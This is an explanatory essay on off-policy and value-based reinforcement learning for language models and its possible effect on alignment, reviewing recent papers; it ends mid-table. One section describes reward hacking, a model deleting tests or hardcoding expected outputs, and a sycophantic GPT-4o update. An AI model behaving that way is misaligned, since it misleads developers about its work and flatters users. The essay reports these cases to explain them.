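# Would large-scale off-policy reinforcement learning change the alignment of language models?

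## Reinforcement learning for language models: the ideas needed here

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a numerical score, and changes to score higher. Developers use it on a large language model after the model has learned to predict text from a huge body of writing. They have used it to turn text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, and now also use it to train models to work through mathematics problems and to act as agents that run commands, edit files and browse the web over many steps.

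Most reinforcement learning for language models is *on-policy*. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training software adjusts the model and then discards the answers. *Off-policy* methods can learn from answers produced by an older version of the model, another model, or a person. Many of them do so by learning a value function, an estimate of how well things will turn out from a given point. Park (2025), in *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, notes that off-policy training can teach a robot dog to walk from scratch in 20 minutes, because it uses each piece of experience many times. Learned value functions have had no comparable success in language models.

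If off-policy methods came to work at scale, they might change how well models are aligned. A model is aligned to the extent that its behaviour, and whatever goals drive it, match what its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody checked. Few experiments test this effect directly, so much of the argument is based on how the methods work.

### States, actions and values

A language-model agent asked to fix a bug starts from a prompt that contains a bug report and instructions for reaching the code. The text so far is the *state*, s, and whatever the model produces next is the *action*, a. The *policy*, π(a | s), is the rule for choosing the next action. For a language model, it consists of the probabilities the model gives to each possible continuation. Wolfe, in an overview of the field, points out that this is ordinary next-token prediction under other names (a token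 is a word or piece of a word). Each new token extends the text, and the longer text is the next state. The output of the agent's commands also extends the text, but the model does not control that output.

The developer chooses whether an action is one token, one step such as a shell command, or the entire answer. Many implementations treat the entire answer as the action, so an episode has one action and one reward, and there is no later state whose value could be estimated. Much of what follows applies only to episodes with several steps.

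The *reward*, r, is the score. For the repair agent it might be 1 at the end if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some point onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its value. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, which means no discounting. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward scores the response as a whole, so there is no good reason to give its early tokens less credit. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 500-token answer would get less than one percent of the final reward. Lambert expects discounting to matter again for agents, whose steps are separate decisions.

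Three further quantities describe how promising a situation is:

- V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the policy carries on as usual.
- Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual.
- The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average.

Suppose the repair agent has just read an error message. Half the time it opens the configuration file next, and from there it succeeds in 70% of cases. The other half of the time it starts editing at random and succeeds in 10%. Then V is 0.4, and opening the file has a Q of 0.7 and an advantage of +0.3. These numbers depend on the policy, and one that always opened the file would have a V of 0.7 in the same state.

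The true values are unknown, so training systems estimate them. They can average the returns of several attempts or train a *critic*, the part of the system that holds a learned value function. For language models, Wolfe explains, the critic is usually a second language model with an extra output that predicts, at each token, the return to expect from there. The part of the system that acts is called the *actor*.

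### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a *reward model* on these comparisons and use its score in place of human judgement. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this method. According to Lambert, OpenAI fine-tuned a model on roughly 10,000 demonstrations, trained a reward model with comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the model to score higher on that reward model.

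The alternative is to base the reward on a program's check of the model's output. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the program compares the answer with 77. If the task is to write a function for Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function and checks that the tenth number is 55. Lambert uses these examples in *Lecture 5* and adds that the clean division between types of reward is mostly for teaching, since developers now mix checkers, reward models and written rubrics.

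Both checkable and learned rewards are open to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high measured reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* gives the standard coding example for checkable rewards, in which a model rewarded for passing tests deletes the tests or writes the expected outputs straight into the program. An example for learned rewards is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped in April 2025, which endorsed nearly anything a user said. OpenAI withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert in *Lecture 9*, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. Wolfe considers the risk much lower for checkable rewards, which is one reason DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model when it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero.

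*Goal misgeneralization* is a different failure. The reward is correct throughout training, but the model learns a goal that coincides with the intended one only on the training tasks, and it competently pursues that goal in situations where the two differ. If the correct repair in every training task was also the shortest one, an agent might learn to prefer short changes and keep making them in programs that need long ones.

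#### The KL penalty

A common defence against over-fitting to the reward is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point. Write π₀ for a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers y that the current model gives to prompts x. An answer that the model now gives ten times as readily as the original did contributes log 10, or about 2.3. With β at 0.05, a setting that Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, takes from one open-source training library, that answer costs about 0.12 of reward.

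The best policy under this objective multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. An answer that the original model would never give therefore still has probability zero. For other answers, the penalty can be quite weak. At β = 0.05, the probability of a correct answer with reward 1 grows by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, relative to that of a wrong answer with reward 0.

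Recipes differ on whether to include the penalty. Lambert lists recent recipes for training agents that leave it out, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. His team's TMax recipe also sets β to zero, after tests in which a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. In his Lecture 5, however, he describes the penalty as gradually returning for long agent tasks with off-policy data. On-policy training also seems to keep a model near its starting point without any penalty. Lambert reports that Shenfeld and colleagues found that, among the many ways to solve a new task, training on the model's own samples tends to settle on one close to the original model. They found that the use of on-policy data accounted for the whole effect. If that is right, switching to off-policy data removes a restraint that on-policy training provides by default.

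### Two kinds of update

*Policy gradient* methods adjust the model directly. For each action that the model took, they change its weights θ by

Δθ ∝ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. The advantage sets the size of the step, and a negative advantage reverses its direction. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all use this update and differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and limit the step size.

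GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced, samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the repair agent makes eight attempts and two pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the useless tokens in a successful repair. PPO can assign different credit to different tokens because it uses a critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

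The policy gradient formula is an average over the actions that the current policy takes. If the data comes from another model, the formula gives an average over that model's actions instead.

*Q-learning* takes a different path. It learns Q, and the policy follows from it: in each state, take the action with the highest Q. Each piece of data is a single step, made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s'. The method moves Q(s, a) towards the target

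r + γ max Q(s', a')

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best thing to do afterwards. Training reduces the squared gap between Q(s, a) and this target, usually with a slightly older copy of the Q network supplying the right-hand side so that the target does not shift at every step.

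The target does not depend on who chose the action a, or why, so the learner can train on steps from any source. The target also includes the learner's own estimate of the next state's value. Using this estimate instead of the episode's actual outcome is called *bootstrapping*. If the estimate is wrong, the error passes back to the previous state, and such errors can accumulate over a long task.

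When an action is a whole command or paragraph, a language model has too many possible actions to find the maximum Q over all of them. *Actor–critic* methods avoid this by having the actor propose the next action, so the target becomes r plus γ times the average Q of the actions the current policy would take in s'. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the off-policy version, in which the critic learns from stored steps. The actor learns from the stored states only, sampling new actions for the critic to score, so it need not copy poor stored actions.

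### Learning from old data

A *replay buffer* is a store of past steps. The agent adds to it as it works, the training software draws random batches from it, and the oldest steps eventually drop out. The buffer comes to hold steps from many successive versions of the policy. Replay buffers suit Q-learning because its target doesn't depend on which policy took the step.

Policy gradients need a correction when the data came from a different policy, μ, than the current one, π. Each action is multiplied by an *importance weight*, the ratio π(a | s) / μ(a | s). If the old policy took an action with probability 0.2 and the current one would take it with probability 0.4, that action should count double. For a whole sequence the weights multiply, so small differences compound. If the current model is 1% more likely than the old one to produce each token, the weight for a 1,000-token answer is about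 21,000. If it is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few answers then dominate the update, and Levine and colleagues judge the resulting estimates too noisy to be useful in many practical problems.

Training systems therefore limit the importance weights. PPO clips the ratio for each token, so once a good action's ratio rises above 1 + ε, with ε often around 0.2, that token stops contributing to the gradient. Other methods cap the weight at a constant and accept some bias. Both approaches work best when the old and new policies are close. Neither can supply outcomes missing from the data, because reweighting only changes how much each recorded result counts.

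On-policy and off-policy are the ends of a range. *Staleness*, the number of updates the model has had since the data was generated, measures part of that range. Strictly on-policy training has a staleness of zero. PPO commonly takes one to four steps on each batch, so all but the first use slightly old data, though Park and most others still class it as on-policy. Large training systems often generate answers and update the model at the same time, which adds more delay. Replay buffers are further off-policy, with data from many earlier versions of the model. Lambert notes that even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

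*Offline* reinforcement learning is the extreme case of off-policy learning. The learner trains on a fixed dataset, which may come from people or unrelated systems, and tries no actions of its own until training is over. Levine and colleagues describe the central difficulty as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the behavior in the dataset, the policy must act differently, but the data does not show what would happen if it did. A learner that can make new attempts quickly finds out if it has overestimated the value of an untried action, whereas an offline learner does not. One common remedy is *pessimism*, which means deliberately assigning low value to actions that the data does not cover.

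### Reusing data and bootstrapping are separate changes

"Off-policy reinforcement learning" usually means two changes to current practice combined, though either can be made without the other. The first is training on data from earlier versions of the model or from other sources. The second is learning value estimates from other value estimates.

| | Learns from recorded outcomes or preferences | Learns from its own later value estimates |
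| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fresh data** | REINFORCE, GRPO | PPO with a bootstrapped critic |
| **Old data** | Importance-weighted policy gradients, imitation of successful records, DPO | Q-learning, off-policy actor–critic |

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on stored pairs of better and worse answers. It is off-policy by default and has no value function. PPO can fall in either column of the top row, depending on a setting called λ, which controls how much its advantage estimates rely on the critic's value estimates for later states. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a public replication of DeepSeek's reasoning training, set λ to 1, which removes the bootstrapping. It still had a critic, so a method can have a value function without bootstrapping.

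The distinction matters because an argument about alignment may apply to only one of the changes. A model can learn another model's bad habits from old transcripts even without a critic. A small example shows what bootstrapping adds.

Suppose the log of a repair agent contains two sessions. In the first, the agent starts from a user's vague complaint (S), traces the fault to a particular function (M), and changes the wrong line (L). The tests fail, and the reward is 0. In the second, the agent starts from a crash report (T), traces the fault to the same function (M), and changes the right line (H). The reward is 1. In both sessions the reward is given on the last move, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

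Q-learning starts with every value at zero and goes through the four recorded moves repeatedly. The move from M to H ends the session with a reward of 1, so its value becomes 1. The move from M to L stays at 0. The move from S to M has no reward of its own, and its target is

0 + 0.9 × max(1, 0) = 0.9

On the first pass, the method may reach this move before it has learned anything about H, in which case the target is 0. On a later pass, the target becomes 0.9. A policy that follows the highest values will then go from S to M to H, even though nobody took that route.

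Averaging recorded returns instead gives the move from S to M a value of 0, because the only session containing that move earned 0. Importance weights do not help, since any weight times zero is zero. An on-policy learner would probably find the route too, but only by trying it. Once the second session had made H more likely at M, some new attempt from S would pass through M, reach H and earn the reward. Q-learning learns the route without a new attempt, so a person who had read every session in the log would not have seen the resulting behaviour.

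Bootstrapping joins the two records, and taking the maximum raises the value of moving from S to M. If the target instead averaged over what was logged at M, half L and half H, that move would be worth 0.45, which is still well above 0.

Researchers call this *stitching*. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with five states, in which two data-collecting policies together cover a path that neither travels in full. Value learning by bootstrapping can find the path. Methods that imitate whatever action once led to a given goal are not guaranteed to find it, however much data they have, because the start and the goal never occur in the same record. Two well-known methods of this kind failed on such combinations in simulated control tasks, even with abundant data.

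The example depends on both sessions passing through exactly the same M. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) object in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that recorded paths almost never cross outside small toy problems. Any stitching then has to come from the network giving similar values to similar states. They trained agents to move boxes around a grid and tested them on combinations of start and goal absent from training. Critics that learned from complete returns, with no bootstrapping, could also stitch. Bootstrapping did slightly better, but network size made a much bigger difference, and both approaches became brittle as the number of boxes grew. The agents worked in small grid worlds and gathered their own data as they learned, so the result applies to offline training of language models only by analogy.

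The objection is especially strong for language models because their state is the whole text so far. A session that began with a complaint never has the same text as one that began with a crash report, even when both arrive at the same function. A critic would join the two only if its network treated the transcripts as similar in the respects that matter for the repair. Large language models are good at detecting such similarities, so stitching is plausible for them with or without bootstrapping. They can also misclassify different situations as similar, and the critic would then assign a high value to a route that does not work.

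## How far language-model training has moved off-policy

Developers already train language models on slightly old data, mainly to save time. In published experiments, researchers have trained on data generated hundreds of updates earlier. Bootstrapping from old data has advanced much less.

### Why training is never exactly on-policy

Large training systems generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, each holding its own copy of the model. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities even when their weights are identical, so Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that practical training is off-policy even when engineers intend otherwise. Earlier measurements they cite linked sudden growth in the probability gap to collapses in GRPO training. Engineers can modify the generating program to match the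 trainer more closely, but that slows generation.

Delay usually widens the gap between the model that writes the answers and the model being trained. Some answers take much longer to write than others, and a system that waits for the slowest one leaves processors idle. The wait is longer still for agents. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of software-repair tasks, where collecting even a small batch of attempts can take over 100 minutes and more than 80 rounds of commands. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by letting the generator keep writing while the trainer updates the model, and they copy the new weights to the generator at intervals. By the time the trainer uses an answer, the version of the model that wrote it may be several updates old.

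Training on older answers can save a lot of time. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) ran an asynchronous system in which answers could be at most four updates old, and the trainer spent 24.2% of its time waiting. When they raised the cap to 1,024 updates and changed the training rule to handle older answers, waiting fell to 0.6% and training time fell from 22.3 hours to 17.4, with almost the same accuracy.

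The developers of the largest open models have adapted their training to off-policy data. Ritter and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2's training drops answers that the current model has become unlikely to give. They also list Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the models trained with a type of squared loss that suits both fresh and old data. *Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Kimi K1.5, kept complete and half-finished answers in a buffer. But the delay between generating an answer and training on it is usually short. Tian and colleagues give four updates per batch of answers as the typical setting for GRPO.

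### Where old data breaks training

Even modest delays can make training worse. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch. Accuracy was lower with 16 updates than with 4 for all three algorithms tested, with or without the paper's proposed correction, although 80% to 95% of tokens still passed its test for being effectively on-policy. In *BAPO* (2025), GRPO became less stable as its data got older, and the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell faster. A model with low entropy keeps giving nearly the same answers, so it discovers fewer new ones.

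Zheng and colleagues went much further and trained on answers that were at least 256 updates old, using each answer once. Ordinary GRPO did worse with these answers than with fresh ones on all six models they tested. When they removed the clipping of importance weights, accuracy rose well above that of the clipped run, sometimes matching training on fresh data, and then collapsed. So the old answers contained enough information to learn from, but clipping had been discarding it.

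An analysis of 90 million training tokens helped explain this. Clipping disproportionately affected tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain, including words such as "First", "Thus" and "verify" that begin or redirect a step of reasoning. These tokens provide much of the useful training signal, but they also cause much of the instability when the data is old. The researchers' method, M2PO, applies a limit to the whole batch instead of to each token. It drops the tokens with the most extreme importance weights until the average squared logarithm of the weights falls below 0.04. On a 32-billion-parameter model, this removed 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% for ordinary clipping.

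| Average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks (%) | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

The comparison slightly favors old data. The fresh-data column uses ordinary GRPO, so some of M2PO's advantage may come from its better rule for dropping tokens. Still, the performance loss from a delay of 256 updates had almost disappeared.

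Tian and colleagues increased the delay to 1,024 updates and found a more specific cause of collapse. They divided 4,096 updates into four stages. In each stage the model wrote a large set of answers and then trained on it for 1,024 updates, each using a different part of the set. Accuracy levelled off early with normal clipping, but with much looser clipping it rose quickly and then collapsed midway through training.

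The trouble came from failed answers. Suppose a failed answer opens with a sentence that the model has since learned almost never to write. The correct importance weight for a later token would include the ratios of all the tokens before it, so it would be close to zero. GRPO uses only the token's own ratio, which may be near 1, so it can keep training on the rest of the answer at nearly full weight.

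An experiment supported this account. Training still collapsed when the researchers ignored only the tokens that had become extremely unlikely, but it was stable when they kept those tokens and ignored the other tokens that came after the first unlikely one. Their method, μ-GRPO, drops a whole failed answer once the probability of any of its tokens has fallen below a small fraction of its original value, such as one ten-thousandth.

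It matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of about 1.5 on average. On Qwen3-8B, the largest model, it scored 48.2% against GRPO's 50.3%. Scores also fell when the data was too old. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 48.0% when it generated new answers every 1,024 updates, but only 45.7% when it trained for all 4,096 updates on answers from the original model.

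The number of updates is a poor measure of how far a model has moved, because updates differ in size. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the number of updates between weight copies and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the product of the two determined whether training collapsed, so doubling the number of updates between copies halved the largest learning rate that avoided collapse.

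In the unstable runs, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. At every interval where training collapsed, it did so after 32 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷. A smaller learning rate could therefore prevent a collapse or only delay it. Some runs improved on both training and test problems before collapsing, so a developer who stopped early could have judged them stable. The researchers also tracked how closely successive updates agreed in direction, as a possible warning sign. Near the boundary between stable and unstable settings, this agreement rose only shortly before the collapse.

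These results are hard to reconcile in detail, and no single number of updates marks the point where old data becomes unusable. The GRPO runs that collapsed in this study used answers at most 31 updates old, while Zheng and colleagues' clipped GRPO did not collapse at 256, though its accuracy was lower. The models differed, and so did the pattern of delay, which dropped to zero at each copy in one system and stayed constant in the other.

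Wan and colleagues reuse past data cautiously, and much of what they reuse is a record of which questions were hard. Their system keeps two stores. One holds questions the model used to fail, which the current model periodically tries again so that it learns from new answers. The other holds good past answers, but only from the three most recent training steps, because older ones risked destabilizing training. They report an average improvement of 12.5% over GRPO on mathematics, planning and visual geometry.

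### Losses designed for old data

The methods so far repair GRPO. Ritter and colleagues replaced its loss with one that suits old data from the start, in a method called OAPL. It begins from the penalized objective in the previous section, reward minus β times a KL divergence. The penalty is measured from μ, the older copy of the model that wrote the answers, instead of from the original model. For the best policy under this objective, every answer y to a prompt x satisfies

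β log [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)] = r(x, y) − V\*(x)

where V\*(x) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over μ's answers. V\* lies between the average reward of those answers and the best reward among them, and a smaller β moves it towards the best. OAPL estimates V\* from a group of answers to the same prompt, then trains the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

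In the repair agent example, with two passes in eight attempts and β = 1, V\* is log((2e + 6)/8), or about 0.36. The right-hand side is 0.64 for a passing attempt and −0.36 for a failing one. The loss is zero when each passing attempt is e⁰·⁶⁴, or 1.9, times as likely as it was under the old copy, and each failing attempt is 0.7 times as likely. The loss uses no importance weights or clipping, and these targets stay the same however far the current model has moved. If an update overshoots them, the next one moves the model back toward them.

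In the mathematics experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with OAPL used answers up to 50 updates old. It outperformed a model trained with GRPO, whose data was at most one step old, on all three sets of competition problems. OAPL training also stayed stable with 100 updates between weight copies. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL, and the OAPL model gained more on average from many attempts at each problem.

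For programming, the researchers tried to match DeepCoder, a public 14-billion-parameter model trained with a modified GRPO. They started from the same base model, had it write eight answers to each problem, and discarded the problems it never solved. They trained on the answers to the rest for about 400 updates without generating new ones. They then collected one more set of answers, to 4,000 problems, and trained on it for four passes. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems, after about 200,000 generated answers instead of 650,000.

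That comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers could not reproduce the 60.6% that DeepCoder's makers had published, and measured a lower score. They also reported the best of four saved versions of their own model. DeepCoder's early answers were limited to half the length, although counting each of those as half an answer still leaves DeepCoder at about 580,000 answers. The large saving in generated answers looks more secure than the exact tie in accuracy.

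OAPL includes a KL penalty in every update, but it only weakly keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers tried 0.01 and 0.001 for the β in the loss, and a larger value for estimating V\*. Both loss values are smaller than the 0.05 in the earlier example, where the penalty was already weak. The penalty's reference point also moves, because each new copy of the weights becomes the next μ. The researchers left out any penalty for departing from the original model because they wanted only to maximize the reward.

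In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same squared loss but keep the anchor fixed at the original model. Each answer's target therefore never changes, so the answer can stay in the buffer throughout training. Their buffer mixed the model's own answers, old and new, with correct and incorrect solutions written by a larger DeepSeek model. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. For the smaller model, keeping old answers instead of discarding them raised average accuracy on four maths benchmarks by 1.87 percentage points.

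A theoretical result helps explain why losses of this family tolerate data from any source. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that, within a broad class of policy-gradient updates, only two kinds can leave the best policy unchanged once training has reached it. One uses importance weights for whole answers, which are too noisy for long texts. The other uses a KL penalty and subtracts a baseline equal to V\*. At the best policy, the reward minus the penalty equals V\* for every answer, so training on any answer leaves the model unchanged, whatever the answer's source. However, to guarantee that training gets close to that policy, the data must cover the answers that any candidate policy would give. The paper also shows that shifting the baseline can relax this condition, because the shift acts as a form of pessimism.

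### Learning values from a replay buffer

None of the methods above trains a value function, or critic, to judge partial answers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he fully expected value functions to be used in future, if they were not already. He said they would make learning faster. A model might follow a line of reasoning for a thousand steps and then conclude that it leads nowhere. With a value function, it could learn at that point that the line was a poor choice, without waiting for the final reward. He gave no results to support this forecast.

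Researchers had already tried to adapt Q-learning to language models. Hong, Dragan and Levine's Q-SFT (2024) changed the ordinary fine-tuning loss so that the model's token probabilities represented Q-values. Clavier and colleagues' ShiQ (2025) derived a token-by-token loss from the Q-learning equations and could train on old data. Neither used a separate critic.

*Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach and adds a replay buffer. Its method, ReVal, treats the model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into token probabilities, as Q-values. ReVal combines two training signals. The first, computed at each step, measures how closely the value of a token agrees with the value of the text that follows it, using the original model's probabilities as a guide. The second is the checker's result for the whole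 answer.

To get its loss, ReVal adds up the step-by-step errors over the entire answer and then squares the total. The value of each partial answer enters this sum twice, once as the state after one token and once as the state before the next, with opposite signs. All these values cancel except the one for the prompt. What remains is

( log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β + V(x) − V₀(x) )²

where V(x) and V₀(x) are values computed from the logits of the current and reference models at the prompt. This is almost OAPL's loss divided by β². The main difference is that OAPL estimates the prompt's value from a group of answers, while ReVal gets it from the model's logits.

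ReVal is therefore a smaller step towards Q-learning than its derivation suggests. It does not train the estimated value of a partial answer towards that of a later one, so it lacks the mechanism that joined the two repair sessions in the earlier example. Cao and colleagues support this reading with a proof that a policy gradient with a KL penalty and a group-average baseline is equivalent to the loss of TBRM, the method that ReVal modifies.

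The replay buffer also keeps each answer for only five rounds, because it holds 5,120 answers and each round adds 1,024 new ones. In each round, the model makes two updates on random samples from the buffer. An answer contributes to about two updates on average and is never more than about ten updates old, far below the delays that M2PO and OAPL tolerate.

Wang and colleagues compared ReVal with GRPO on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On the smaller model, ReVal scored 32.1% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, against 29.4% for GRPO, a difference of less than one problem. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 33.3% against 28.8%. On the larger model, ReVal was slightly worse on AIME24 (34.0% against 34.8%) and better on GPQA (24.8% against 20.4%). GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and some of the larger model's gain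 may come from giving a readable answer more often. Averaged over seven benchmarks, ReVal led by 2.2 points on the smaller model and 1.2 on the larger.

ReVal learned 4.3 times as fast as GRPO on average, but that was when the researchers trained on a single problem. In a fuller test with one answer per prompt, it needed about 18% less time to reach its best results. Generating answers in that test took 36.8 seconds, compared with 2.8 for updating the model, so methods that reuse answers have more to gain where generation is slow.

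ReVal also needed to reset its reference model to the current model, because progress on the 7-billion-parameter model otherwise stopped after about 200 steps. Like OAPL, it therefore limits how far the model moves between resets, but not how far it moves in total.

### How much of the shift has happened

Training on data a few updates old is common, including for some of the largest open models. If such short delays had a large effect on alignment, models in use today would already show it, though none of the studies in this section looked for such an effect. Published experiments have successfully trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on data hundreds of updates old, and models of up to 8 billion on data about a thousand updates old. Those experiments used mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and they measured accuracy, stability and cost.

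Language models are not yet guided through long tasks by a critic that learns by bootstrapping from a large store of old experience, which is the part of off-policy reinforcement learning with the most distinctive consequences. ReVal comes closest among these methods, but its step-by-step values cancel out and its tasks are single answers. So whether language models will be trained with value learning over many steps is a much more open question than whether they will be trained on old data.

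## Why value learning has struggled with long tasks

Seohong Park's essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* distinguishes scaling in width, which means learning more tasks of similar difficulty, from scaling in depth, which means learning longer and harder ones. Park accepts that earlier studies showed reinforcement learning scaling in width, but argues that Q-learning does not yet scale in depth and puts the limit at roughly 100 meaningful decisions.

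The argument that value learning struggles with long tasks is partly historical. DeepMind's AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero mastered board games without bootstrapping, and OpenAI's Dota 2 player used PPO. Park knew of no success on that scale from Q-learning with one-step targets, and asked readers to send any examples. The other argument is that bootstrapping errors accumulate over a long task.

### How the errors add up

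Suppose a task has H steps, and the network misses each target by at most ε when it learns a value. Let Eₖ be the largest possible error with k steps to go. The target already contains the next state's error, shrunk by γ, and the network adds its own miss:

Eₖ = ε + γ Eₖ₋₁, with E₀ = 0

Applying this H times gives

E_H = ε(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴴ⁻¹) = ε(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)

A technical commentary on Park's essay, *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, describes the accumulated error with the same kind of discounted sum. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.999 and 1,000 steps, the error can reach about 6.3. If the only reward is 1 on the last step, the correct value at the start is 0.37.

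A common remedy is the *n-step return*, a target that adds the next n recorded rewards to an estimate of the value after them. Each *backup* (one update of a value from a later one) then covers n steps, so with n = 50 the same task needs 20 backups instead of 1,000. For the same ε, the error is at most about 0.13.

These are worst cases, in which every error has the same sign. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, with a typical size of 0.01, the one-step total would usually be about 0.2. In practice the errors cancel less than this, because taking a maximum favors overestimates. The bound also assumes that ε holds for every action the maximum considers, including actions missing from the data. A 50-step target may well have a larger ε, because the sum of 50 recorded rewards varies more than a single reward and depends on the old policy's actions, including its mistakes.

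The assumption that ε is fixed also matters. If the learner keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, repeated updates can drive the error to zero, however long the task. A neural network uses the same weights to compute all its values, so correcting one value also changes others. The *Notes* explain that this can remove the guarantee that errors shrink from one round of updates to the next, and that a larger network does not restore it.

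Discounting limits the sum, which Park says is why practitioners rarely set γ above 0.999. Language models are usually trained with γ = 1, which makes the bound εH, or 10 in the example. Policy gradient methods are less affected because they can estimate advantages from long stretches of actual rewards, though these estimates are noisier.

### Experiments with a billion steps

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) first tested this account on a toy combination-lock task with 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The training data covered the positions and actions evenly, so missing data could not explain a failure.

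The researchers compared Q-learning with one-step and 64-step backups. Both versions missed their immediate targets by similar amounts, but the one-step values were much further from the true ones, and the errors grew with distance from the end of the task. A developer watching only the training loss would not have noticed these errors. Using a larger network or a lower learning rate gave little or no improvement.

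The main experiments used four simulated robot tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for learning from recorded data how to reach goals. In one task, a robot arm must move eight cubes into place. In two others, the arm must press buttons to solve a Lights Out puzzle, which has 20 buttons in one task and 24 in the other. In the fourth, a humanoid robot must walk through a giant maze. Scripts generated up to a billion steps of random activity for each task, about a thousand times the usual amount. The researchers gave the learners exact positions instead of camera images, to remove other sources of difficulty.

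None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, and all of them scored zero on the cubes. One method imitated the data, two (IQL and SAC+BC) bootstrapped one step at a time, and one (CRL) learned values without bootstrapping. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded in 17% of attempts after training on a million steps of data and 16% after training on a billion. In both cases, every success was on the same one of the five test goals.

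Nine attempted fixes also failed to work across all four tasks, though some helped on individual tasks, particularly the maze. The fixes included networks up to 35 times larger (591 million parameters), Transformers, ten critics instead of two, larger batches and five times as much training.

Shortening the horizon worked much better. The horizon is the number of steps over which the learner must chain its values or plan its actions. The simplest version kept SAC+BC and its network the same but used backups of 25 steps for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. Another version split the policy into one part that chose a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and another that chose actions to reach it. The right move is easier to learn when the goal is nearby, because the right move towards a distant goal may depend on the layout of the whole maze.

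The paper's own method, SHARSA, does both. A policy trained to imitate the data proposes 32 subgoals, and a critic trained with long backups picks the one it rates highest. A second imitation policy then chooses the actions to reach that subgoal. The critic learns what tended to follow in the data, without taking a maximum over possible choices during training. Replacing it with a critic that leaned towards the best recorded outcomes did not improve results.

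| Success rate (%), a billion steps of data unless stated | SAC+BC, one-step backups | SAC+BC, 25- or 50-step backups | Two-level imitation, no critic | SHARSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
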